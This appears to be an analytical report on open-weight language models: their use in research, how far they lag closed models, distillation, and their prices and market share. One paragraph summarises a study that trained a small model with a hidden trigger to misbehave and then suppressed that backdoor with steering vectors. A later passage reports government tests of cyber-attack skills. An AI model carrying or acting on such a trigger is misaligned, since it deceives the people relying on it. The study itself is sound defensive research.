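Larger studies have counted the models that appear in published papers. Trišović and colleagues examined about half a million papers that cite AI models released by 2024. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted were open. However, 62% of the adoption they found was of image models, many from the years when developers routinely published weights. Use of closed models started from a much smaller base but grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24% for open models.

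Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, examined only language models, in a collection of 21 million articles that runs to June 2026. Software separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, and removed statements thanking a chatbot for writing help, which left about 157,000 papers. Those that relied on a single family of models are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose one. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 80.9% of these papers in 2023 and in 44.2% in the first half of 2026, when 44.0% used an open-weight family.

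Most of the recent growth came from Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen alone appeared in 22.0% of the single-family papers in 2026. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. Zackary Dunivin compared authors at Chinese institutions with authors who had no visible link to China. The table shows the estimated chance that a single-family paper from 2026 used each kind of model, after adjusting for research field.

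| Authors | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No visible link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Dunivin argues that authors in China do not value openness for its own sake, because they don't use Llama and other Western open-weight models more than their colleagues elsewhere. This does not quite follow, since someone who is happy with Qwen has little reason to add Llama. Still, many researchers probably chose Qwen because it was good, cheap or strong in Chinese. If Alibaba had kept the weights private, some of them would have used Qwen as a paid service and others would have used GPT. The 44.0% is therefore an upper bound on the share of these papers that depended on open weights.

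The split by country is less certain than the overall trend. Among papers with usable information on the authors' institutions, the open-weight share in 2026 was only 35.8%. That information was available for 77% of single-family papers but only about 40% of those that used Qwen in 2026. If most of the missing authors work in China, the true difference between the two groups of authors is larger than measured.

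Open weights do not seem to help poorer countries in the way that cheaper satellite images did. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, studied 74,029 papers on language technology and found that countries whose researchers used more open-weight language models tended to be richer. A ten percentage point higher share of open-weight use was associated with 20% to 33% more GDP per person. Closed models had the weakest link with wealth, probably because their users need no expensive hardware. These are only correlations, and rich countries differ in many other ways. Public services can reduce the need for researchers to have their own hardware. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers examine the activations of popular open-weight models for free, as Michaelov and colleagues note.

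### Papers that nobody can repeat

Dong and colleagues also measured what happens when researchers depend on models that companies can withdraw. They identified every model used in each paper and matched the closed ones to the retirement dates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish. Nearly half of the papers since 2023 used a closed model from one of these companies, and 95% of those used one from OpenAI.

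By June 2026, 71.6% of the papers that used these closed models relied on at least one version that its developer had marked for retirement, and 34.3% relied on at least one that the developer had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down. The real numbers are probably higher, because authors gave the exact version in only 14% of cases and often wrote just "ChatGPT".

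When a company shuts down a closed model, researchers can no longer repeat experiments that used it, though the results may still be correct. This matters most when someone wants to build on the work, and less for the many papers that measure how well a model did on some task, because those results would be out of date even if the model were still running. For example, if a researcher proposed a better way of prompting GPT-3.5 and the company has shut down the version used, a newer method can only be tested on a newer model, and nobody can tell which of the two caused any improvement. With an open-weight model, anyone could run both methods on the old version and compare them.

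### Ideas that reached the leading models

All of this work could be useful without making the best models improve any faster. One way to check whether public research speeds them up is to trace where a strong model's methods came from. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which were among the strongest open-weight models when they came out and whose developers described their training in detail. Barnett listed 36 techniques that the developers used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Universities introduced seven and companies introduced the rest.

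The table shows how this happens, using three of the university techniques and one that an open developer adopted from a closed one. The last column gives the compute used in the original experiments.

| Technique | Introduced by | Later used in | Operations (billions of billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | A German university, 2017 | Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 | 18 |
| RMSNorm | A British university, 2019 | Llama 3 | 137 |
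| FlashAttention | An American university, 2022 | Llama 3 | 622 |
| Fill-in-the-middle | OpenAI, 2022 | DeepSeek-V3 | 65,500 |

AdamW is an optimizer, the rule that decides how to change the weights after each batch of training data. Training is more stable if the weights also shrink a little at every step, but older optimizers mixed the shrinking with the learning, so that some weights shrank less than intended. AdamW separates the two:

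new *W* = (1 − ηλ)*W* − η*U*

Here *U* is the change computed from the data, η is the size of the step and λ sets how fast the weights shrink. RMSNorm keeps activations from growing too large as they pass through the layers, and it takes little compute. FlashAttention computes attention, the part of the model that compares each word with the others. It gives the same result as standard attention but moves less data in and out of the chip's slow memory, so a company can adopt it without worrying that a larger model will learn differently.

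Fill-in-the-middle trains models to complete a gap in a text, which is useful for writing code. The training program moves a passage to the end of a document, so that the model learns to predict it from the text that came before and after it. OpenAI published the method while keeping its best models private. Even though the method was public, DeepSeek ran its own tests before relying on it, and these took about 30% more computing than OpenAI's experiments.

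The optimizer Muon, a more recent case, came out of a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, published it as free code and compared it with AdamW and other optimizers on a model with only 124 million weights. An essay by varunneal reports that the contest record fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes in a year, partly because contestants kept refining Muon, much as the MathWorks entrants refined one another's code.

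An ordinary optimizer's changes to a matrix of weights tend to follow a few dominant directions. The Muon optimizer rescales each change so that all of its directions have equal size, so the weaker ones can contribute more. According to varunneal, the Chinese developers of the large open-weight models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 adopted Muon within about a year.

Public work on Muon has continued. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) proposes shrinking the weights less as the steps get smaller late in training. With this change, a model with about 930 million weights reached the same error in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Because the method was public, Anuj Apte, who works at the bank JPMorganChase, could also show by counterexample that an earlier published proof about Muon was wrong.

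These histories show that ideas from public research got into models near the frontier, but not how much each technique added or whether the frontier would have been lower without these ideas. Someone else might have found the same techniques soon afterwards. Apte notes, for instance, that another researcher had already proposed the same shrinking rule for a different reason.

Barnett's list is also biased towards ideas that are easy to trace. Developers tend to cite their own work, and closed companies rarely publish their training recipes, so outsiders can't trace Muon or FlashAttention into Claude or GPT in the same way. The list is still good evidence that a closed laboratory could use these ideas, since the papers and code are public.

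Few of these ideas needed released weights. AdamW, RMSNorm and FlashAttention were tested mainly by training small models from scratch, as are entries in the Muon contest. The researchers needed published methods and code, and the leading developers took the same from them. Released weights are much more useful for work that begins with a finished model, such as fine-tuning and the study of activations, but Barnett left out everything that happens after pretraining.

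### Small models and large ones

Researchers who start from released weights mostly use small models. Dong and colleagues found that the median open-weight model in the papers they studied had 8 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 350 times as many. Trišović and colleagues found a similar pattern across science as a whole. In 2024 the average model that developers built was 6.9 times as large as the average model that scientists adopted, whereas in 2015 it had been smaller. Papers that used larger models appeared in better journals and received more citations, but this may be because well-funded groups can afford both larger models and other things that help a paper succeed.

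Researchers who work on small models can still contribute to the frontier. Barnett calculated that about half of the 36 techniques needed no more computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But these figures cover only the experiments in the original papers, and a company usually has to test an idea again at a much larger scale before using it in an expensive training run. The computing used to develop new techniques was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, Barnett projects, the typical new technique in 2028 will need around a thousand H100s, which few university groups can get.

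Findings about how finished models behave may carry over to larger ones too. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the AI company Martian, describes experiments with steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In one, researchers trained a model with half a billion weights to misbehave whenever its input contained a hidden trigger, and found a steering vector that suppressed the behaviour. After they translated the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the trigger worked less than 5% of the time, down from almost always. In another, vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion weights worked in a model with 8 billion. The two experiments together cost less than $80 in computing.

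Upadhyay and colleagues expect the same to hold for models with hundreds of billions of weights, but the largest model in the steering experiments they describe has 8 billion. They want governments to make each leading laboratory publish a small model trained on the same data as its largest one, at an estimated cost of under $100,000. Outsiders could then study a model much closer to the frontier than a separately trained small one, but they would still depend on the laboratory to check whether their findings held for the large model.

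## How quickly open-weight models catch up with the frontier

Researchers outside the big companies mostly use small models, but a few companies publish the weights of models that come close to the best closed ones. People on all sides of the openness debate cite how far these models lag behind, but the figure depends a good deal on how they calculate it.

### From a score to a number of days

For example, Raschka calculates Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind closed models with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because that index keeps the same scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

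This lag is smallest, at 64 days, when the open-weight model is released. It then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. If a new open-weight leader appeared every three months, each 64 days behind on release, the lag would average about 109 days over the whole period.

Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so measuring the lag requires choosing which closed model counts as the match. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored between two closed models on most scales. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted the time back to both. Scaling01 also fitted smooth trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models and measured the distance between the lines. The table adds Raschka's figure for the same model.

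| How Kimi K3 was compared | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest closed models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights came out | 3.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, nearest closed models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, trend lines | 6.1 |

The same model can therefore be six weeks or six months behind the frontier, depending mostly on the index used. Kimi K3 is strong at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, draws on many benchmarks and adjusts for the difficulty of each.

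### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better, so an open-weight model could count as a match with a slightly lower score. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the 2026 lag rose to six months, a larger change than the one-month increase between the two periods.

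The lag depends just as much on subject matter. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the falling lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe this and repeated the exercise on 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks. The average lag was flat at just under five months. In coding it had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind on the Progress Index.

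Developers can also train a model on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score by more than its ability. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see, and suspects that the models' developers train harder for the public ones. In Moonshot's published results, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, on 19 of 35 benchmarks. But scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch keeps mostly private.

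Governments test the cyber skills of open-weight models directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise put GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber skills, and six months behind overall.

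The two governments' results agree well, but they measure the age of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched, not how long it will take to match the best closed models of the day. In April 2026, AISI had seen some of its largest jumps ever, from two closed models that GLM-5.2 did not equal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model on its own cyber index in October. The lag may therefore have stopped shrinking, though Epoch's tests differ from the governments'.

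Forecasts of the forward-looking lag are less reliable. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would need 9 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, one of those two models, which Anthropic had launched in April. By November, seven months after that launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro had outscored Claude Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos Preview, on the Progress Index. The projection, however, used a different measure, the ECI.

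*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, rejects the idea of one continuous trend and argues that every benchmark belongs to an era. A benchmark is designed to separate the models of its day, and it stops being informative once developers have improved their models so much that nearly all of them do well. The paper divides the history into early scaling, reasoning and agents, chooses new benchmarks for each, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the model that opened the era. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, and 4.8 to 6 months to match the first agent models. The paper concludes that the time halves with each era.

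Three eras are very few points for a trend, and the closed companies also sped up. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the leaders released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Measured in release cycles, open-weight developers fell further behind, because they took about two cycles to catch up with o1-preview and about three to catch up with the first agent models.

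Older figures suggest the lag was once longer. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The lag has since moved up and down. On the Progress Index, Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 at 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek R1 at 130, Kimi K3 at 95 and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, at 175. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo models, wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that the lag was holding steady at about six months, and expected six to nine in future. Nearly all the broad estimates for 2026 fall between three and seven months. The lower ones rely on public, coding-heavy tests and the higher ones on private or cyber tests.

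All of these lags are measured between release dates, and closed companies often wait before releasing a model. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, and they estimate that Anthropic waited up to 114 days with one of its recent models. If an open-weight developer publishes at once and its closed rival waits 114 days, the release dates understate the real lag by almost four months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the lag between releases from the time a particular person or group needs to get a substitute, which also depends on their hardware and skills.

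### Months and points

A lag in months and a gap in points can move in different directions. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag in early 2026 came with a gap of 8 ECI points, so the frontier was advancing by roughly 2 points a month (or 1.3 with the stricter six-month lag). If the frontier sped up to 4 points a month and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would double to 16 points. If the gap stayed at 8 points instead, the lag would fall to two months without open-weight models becoming any more competitive.

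Gaps in test scores can also close simply because scores cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a closed model scores 90% on a test and an open-weight one 70%, and a year later their successors score 99% and 97%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, but the open-weight model makes three times as many mistakes in both years. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending on computing grows exponentially. The proof assumes only that performance never falls as computing increases and that both developers benefit from better chips and methods. On measures without a limit, the leader usually stays ahead.

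The length of task a model can complete is one such measure. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Closed models doubled their task length every 5.5 months, so at any given time the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model could (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the closed model can handle twelve-hour tasks, the open-weight one can handle tasks of about seven hours, a large difference for someone who wants to hand over a full day's work.

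Mozilla also found that open-weight models doubled their task length every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. This is the same kind of extrapolation that predicted the lag would vanish on 3 December, and Mozilla describes its own fit as simplified.

### How followers catch up

Companies that publish weights usually have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so a tenfold shortage reduces capability by less than tenfold. But if the leaders' effective computing power grows, say, tenfold a year, a company with a tenth as much should still be a year behind. The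 actual lag is shorter, so something besides their own computing power must be helping followers stay closer than that.

Some of the catch-up comes from published methods, and from knowing that something is possible. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its debut, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design had built a program that scored 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for the original. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1-preview. However, a developer who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Methods also spread from followers to leaders, who read the followers' papers too, as Epoch AI points out.

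Followers also build on one another. Lambert thinks Chinese companies gain a great deal by adopting their peers' openly published ideas, as several did with the Muon optimizer. Followers can also reuse the models themselves. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines trained on data generated by the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

Staff who change companies take knowledge with them, though this probably helps the leading companies more than their followers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

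The most disputed source of help for open-weight models is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. In the original, stricter sense, the smaller model learns the probabilities the stronger one gives to every possible next word, but users of a closed service normally see only the text. Distillation is cheap because the stronger model already supplies good answers, which are expensive to find from scratch. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

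Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives Moonshot's share as about 3.4 million and notes that the company has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3.

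That could be plenty. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) to distil R1 into smaller models. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, as Lambert has suggested, Moonshot's share would be about 34 billion. What the data is worth is harder to say. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the results depended heavily on size:

| Model | Active weights | Score on AIME, a mathematics contest |
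|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

Distillation improved scores on one mathematics benchmark as much as a more than hundredfold increase in pretraining would have, but on a science benchmark it matched only a severalfold increase. From these and other examples, Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives a follower the equivalent of several times more computing power across a broad range of skills, which narrows a tenfold shortage of computing power but doesn't remove it.

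### A leader and a follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts these sources of progress into one equation, to study how long a country leading in AI could pause before a rival overtook it. In simplified form, the follower's progress each month is

*a* + δ(*F* − *F*_B)

where *F* is the leader's capability, *F*_B the follower's, *a* the progress the follower makes through its own research, and δ the fraction of the remaining gap that it closes by learning from the leader. In Gan's full version the follower's own research speeds up as its models and computing power improve.

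In an example run with invented numbers, the leader gains 2 points a month. The follower starts 15 points behind, gains 1.2 points a month from its own research, and closes 10% of the gap each month.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap | Follower's gain in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 112 | 100.3 | 11.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 124 | 114.0 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| 24 | 148 | 139.4 | 8.6 | 2.1 |

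The follower gains quickly at first because it has a lot to copy, then slows as the gap narrows. Suppose the leader gains *v* points a month, while the follower gains *a* points on its own plus a fraction δ of the gap by copying. The gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ, where both improve at the same speed. With *v* = 2, *a* = 1.2 and δ = 0.1, the gap is 8 points, a lag of four months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

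If the leader doubles its speed to 4 points a month and the follower's own research also doubles in speed, the gap settles at 16 points and the lag stays at four months. If the follower's research doesn't speed up, the gap grows to 28 points and the lag to seven months. So a constant lag behind an accelerating frontier means that the followers are accelerating too.

Very different followers can have the same lag:

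| | Relies more on its own research | Relies more on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Own research, points a month | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of the gap closed each month | 10% | 20% |
| Gap once it settles | 8 points | 8 points |
| Lag | 4 months | 4 months |
| Time to catch up if the leader stops | 5.1 months | 8.0 months |

The leader's ideas account for 40% of the follower's progress in the middle column and 80% in the last one. Nobody could distinguish these followers by their scores while the leader advanced steadily. The difference would appear if the leader stopped, because the follower in the last column would soon have little left to learn from it and would have to finish catching up through its own slow research.

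Gan uses this difference to estimate the split, assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. These assumptions imply that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader and that the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month. The 81% is not a measurement, because the twelve months is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and no leader has stopped to test it. A simpler version of the same calculation gives 94% if the follower is four months behind and 58% if it is eight.

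### Which cause matters most

MiniMax and Zhipu AI use far more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI, so copying has not replaced their own research. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged Fable 5.1 by 64 days, less than the length of a three-month training run, so Moonshot probably started work on it before Fable 5.1 went on sale. Moonshot could still have used Fable 5.1's answers in the last stages of training.

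If distillation were the main cause, blocking it should slow the followers down. Anthropic made its accusation in February 2026 and says it has disrupted these campaigns. Moonshot's lag on the Progress Index then fell from 95 days in July to 64 in November. Either the countermeasures failed or Moonshot did not depend much on Claude. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) takes the second view, arguing that stronger models' answers give a new model a useful start but that Chinese companies would not slow down much without them. Lambert adds that companies now rely more on reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and that there is less to copy from a teacher model.

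The White House said in April 2026 that models distilled without permission match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. If a model outperforms the one it was supposedly distilled from, some of its ability must come from another source.

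Other patterns fit every explanation. Chinese models improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index from about autumn 2025, which scaling01 thinks could be a sign of distillation, of training for public tests, or of the general ease of following a known path. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail their competitors. That would happen if they copied the leaders, but also if they moved their own researchers to their weakest areas. Open-weight models are closest to the frontier in coding, where copying is easy, but there is also a lot of public code to learn from, and a computer can check whether a program works.

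### Why a short lag is not evidence of a faster frontier

A short lag shows that capabilities spread quickly from the leaders to the companies that publish weights, but not that publishing weights caused the spread. Followers can distil a closed model by training on outputs they get through its paid service. If distillation explains much of their progress, the lag is short because the leaders sell access to their models, and the followers' publishing of their own weights has little effect on it.

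Closed models can lag behind the frontier too. Epoch AI's data include two Chinese models released on 20 April 2026. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, a difference too small to separate them statistically. A shortage of computing power presumably held both back.

The lag also depends on which developers release their weights. Meta, which used to do so, kept its Muse Spark model closed in April. Muse Spark scored 155.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model in the data at the time, scored 157.7. If Meta had released the weights, the gap between open and closed models on 20 April would have been 2.6 points instead of 6.1, with no change in the frontier or the pace of research that day.

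Gan's equation makes the same separation. Better access to the leader's ideas raises δ, and if δ doubles from 10% to 20% in the first example, the gap settles at 4 points and the lag at two months. The leader still gains 2 points a month, because the equation leaves out any benefit that flows back to it. Real leaders do seem to benefit, since they use published methods, and being followed closely may also change how much they invest. But this benefit is hard to detect from the lag. If openly published research added 0.1 points a month to both sides, the frontier would move 5% faster, but the lag would fall only from 4.0 months to 3.8, a change far smaller than the difference between any two of the indexes.

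## Downstream use: prices, adoption and new products

Most people who build with AI do not need a frontier model. A company sorting customer emails, for example, needs a model that does the job well enough at a price that makes the project worthwhile. An open-weight model a few months behind the leaders could meet both needs.

### How the weights reach users

A company can use a model without downloading it by paying a host, which runs the model on its own machines and charges per million input and output tokens. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, but only the developer and its chosen partners can host a closed one. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found two companies offering OpenAI's GPT-5 and sixteen offering DeepSeek-V3.

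Because all sixteen sell the same weights, they compete on price and speed. Suppose a model costs $0.20 per million tokens to run and one host charges $1. A second host can take its customers by charging $0.60, and a third by charging $0.40, which pushes the price towards $0.20. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one connection, and found that the number of hosts rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Competition was uneven, with ten or more hosts for 14 open models and only one for 137.

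A company can also adapt the weights or run the model on its own machines, which keeps its data in-house but requires chips and people who know how to use them. In a 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers that Mozilla published, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. When asked about obstacles, 27% of developers named computing costs, 26% security or compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

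### Savings that buyers passed up

Nagle and Yue combined OpenRouter's records for May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open ones $0.23. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. Yet the open models handled only 20.7% of the tokens and brought in 4.2% of the revenue.

Buyers sometimes choose closed models over open ones that score higher and cost less. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA by 75% to 67%, and also at coding, for about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 got far more use. For each week, Nagle and Yue listed the closed models that some open model beat on both score and price, and calculated what buyers would have saved by switching. The savings came to between 57% and 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, depending on how they chose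 the replacement. Applying the middle figure of 70.6% to an estimated $35.1 billion market gives savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

OpenRouter handled at most about 1% of that market, so the total is very rough. The calculation also assumes that buyers care only about price and test scores. Marco Taboga of Italy's central bank argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that buyers are paying for a whole service, including software that lets a model search and use tools, guaranteed uptime, and a supplier they can hold to a contract. None of this comes with the weights. Switching also takes work, and a company that would save $10,000 a year on tokens has little reason to switch if retesting its product would cost $50,000. I think the $24.8 billion mostly reflects the value buyers place on things that benchmarks don't measure, plus an unknown amount of habit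 and ignorance.

Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models had not existed, the people who used them would have paid an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year for the cheapest closed models that scored at least as well. The sum is small because relatively few people used open models and closed developers also sell small, cheap models. The estimate is probably too low, since closed developers might have charged more without open competitors.

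*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a much larger estimate, that the narrowing gap between open and closed models was worth 18% to 49% of annual revenue to the developers who buy access to models. The estimate relies on a model of demand and varies nearly threefold with buyers' price sensitivity.

### Open models' share of use in 2026

Open models became much more popular on OpenRouter over the following year. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated their share in early June 2026, and Taboga calculated the share of the closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

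| Date | What is counted | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | Open models (Nagle and Yue) | 20.7% |
| December 2025 | Open models (Demirer and colleagues) | 25% |
| Early June 2026 | Open-weight models (Tunguz) | 69.1% |
| January 2025 | Closed models of four American companies (Taboga) | 64% |
| January 2026 | The same | 62% |
| July 2026 | The same | 23% |

The rise was probably not steady. Demirer and colleagues put the open share at 45% in August 2025 in one section, but write in their introduction that it stayed below 30% throughout. The lower figure agrees better with Nagle and Yue, whose weekly shares ranged from 15% to 30%. Most of the rise therefore seems to have come in the first half of 2026. By August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

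OpenRouter attracts people who like to try different models, so it probably overstates open models' share of the market. It leaves out chatbot subscriptions, which mostly go to closed companies. But it also leaves out models that companies run themselves and much of the traffic that goes directly to hosts. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, the host Together AI says it handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month. All of OpenRouter handled about 58 trillion a week in July, or roughly 250 trillion a month.

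Closed models lost share even though their use grew. Taboga estimates that the four American companies' closed models handled nearly forty times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025, while total use of OpenRouter grew about 110-fold.

### Why so many tokens bring in so little revenue

Most of the gap between the two shares comes from price. If open models handle a share *s* of the tokens and cost a fraction *p* of the closed price, their share of revenue is

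*sp* / (*sp* + 1 − *s*)

In Nagle and Yue's data, open models' share of tokens (*s*) was 0.207 and their price relative to closed models (*p*) was about 0.16. Those values give a revenue share of 4.0%, close to the 4.2% they measured. With Tunguz's 69.1% of tokens and the same *p*, the revenue share would be 26%. But Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports that premium developers' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as other tokens, and at that price gap 69.1% of the tokens would bring in only 7% to 18% of the revenue. These shares are calculated, and measurements as careful as Nagle and Yue's are lacking for late 2026. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) still quotes 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, which match the 2025 figures. Revenue per token has clearly fallen. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's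 own revenue per token dropped by about 60% as Chinese open models passed half of its traffic.

Token counts also exaggerate how much work open models do, because some of them use more tokens for the same job. Taboga notes that Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with a median of 63 million. Its list price was 70% below Claude Fable 5's, but running all the tests cost only 57% less.

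Model choice also depends on the kind of work. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers on OpenRouter chose models with an average score of 0.51 on an index of ability, while people who wanted translations chose models averaging 0.32. The best models scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Much of the demand is for routine jobs that a cheap model can do well enough, and these jobs can use many tokens at little cost.

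The price advantage of open models could shrink. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open model's list price. Since the weights are public, other hosts can undercut DeepSeek if they can run the model more cheaply.

### New products and start-ups

Cheaper models are useful to people who already use AI, but they add to downstream progress only if people do things they would not otherwise have done. Demirer and colleagues estimated how use responds to price by comparing hosts of the same model from day to day. When a host cut its price by 10%, the number of tokens it served rose by slightly more than 10%. Some of that increase came from other hosts, so total use must have risen by less. The response could be much larger in the longer run, because products that are worthwhile only at the lower price take months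 to build.

No study yet seems to isolate how opening a model's weights affects the number of start-ups, products or patents. Nagle and Yue wrote in late 2025 that the value of open models as a base for fine-tuning had yet to be measured. Related studies measure other effects. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), for example, tracks new firms before and after the release of ChatGPT, a closed product, so it tests the effect of generative AI's arrival, not of openness.

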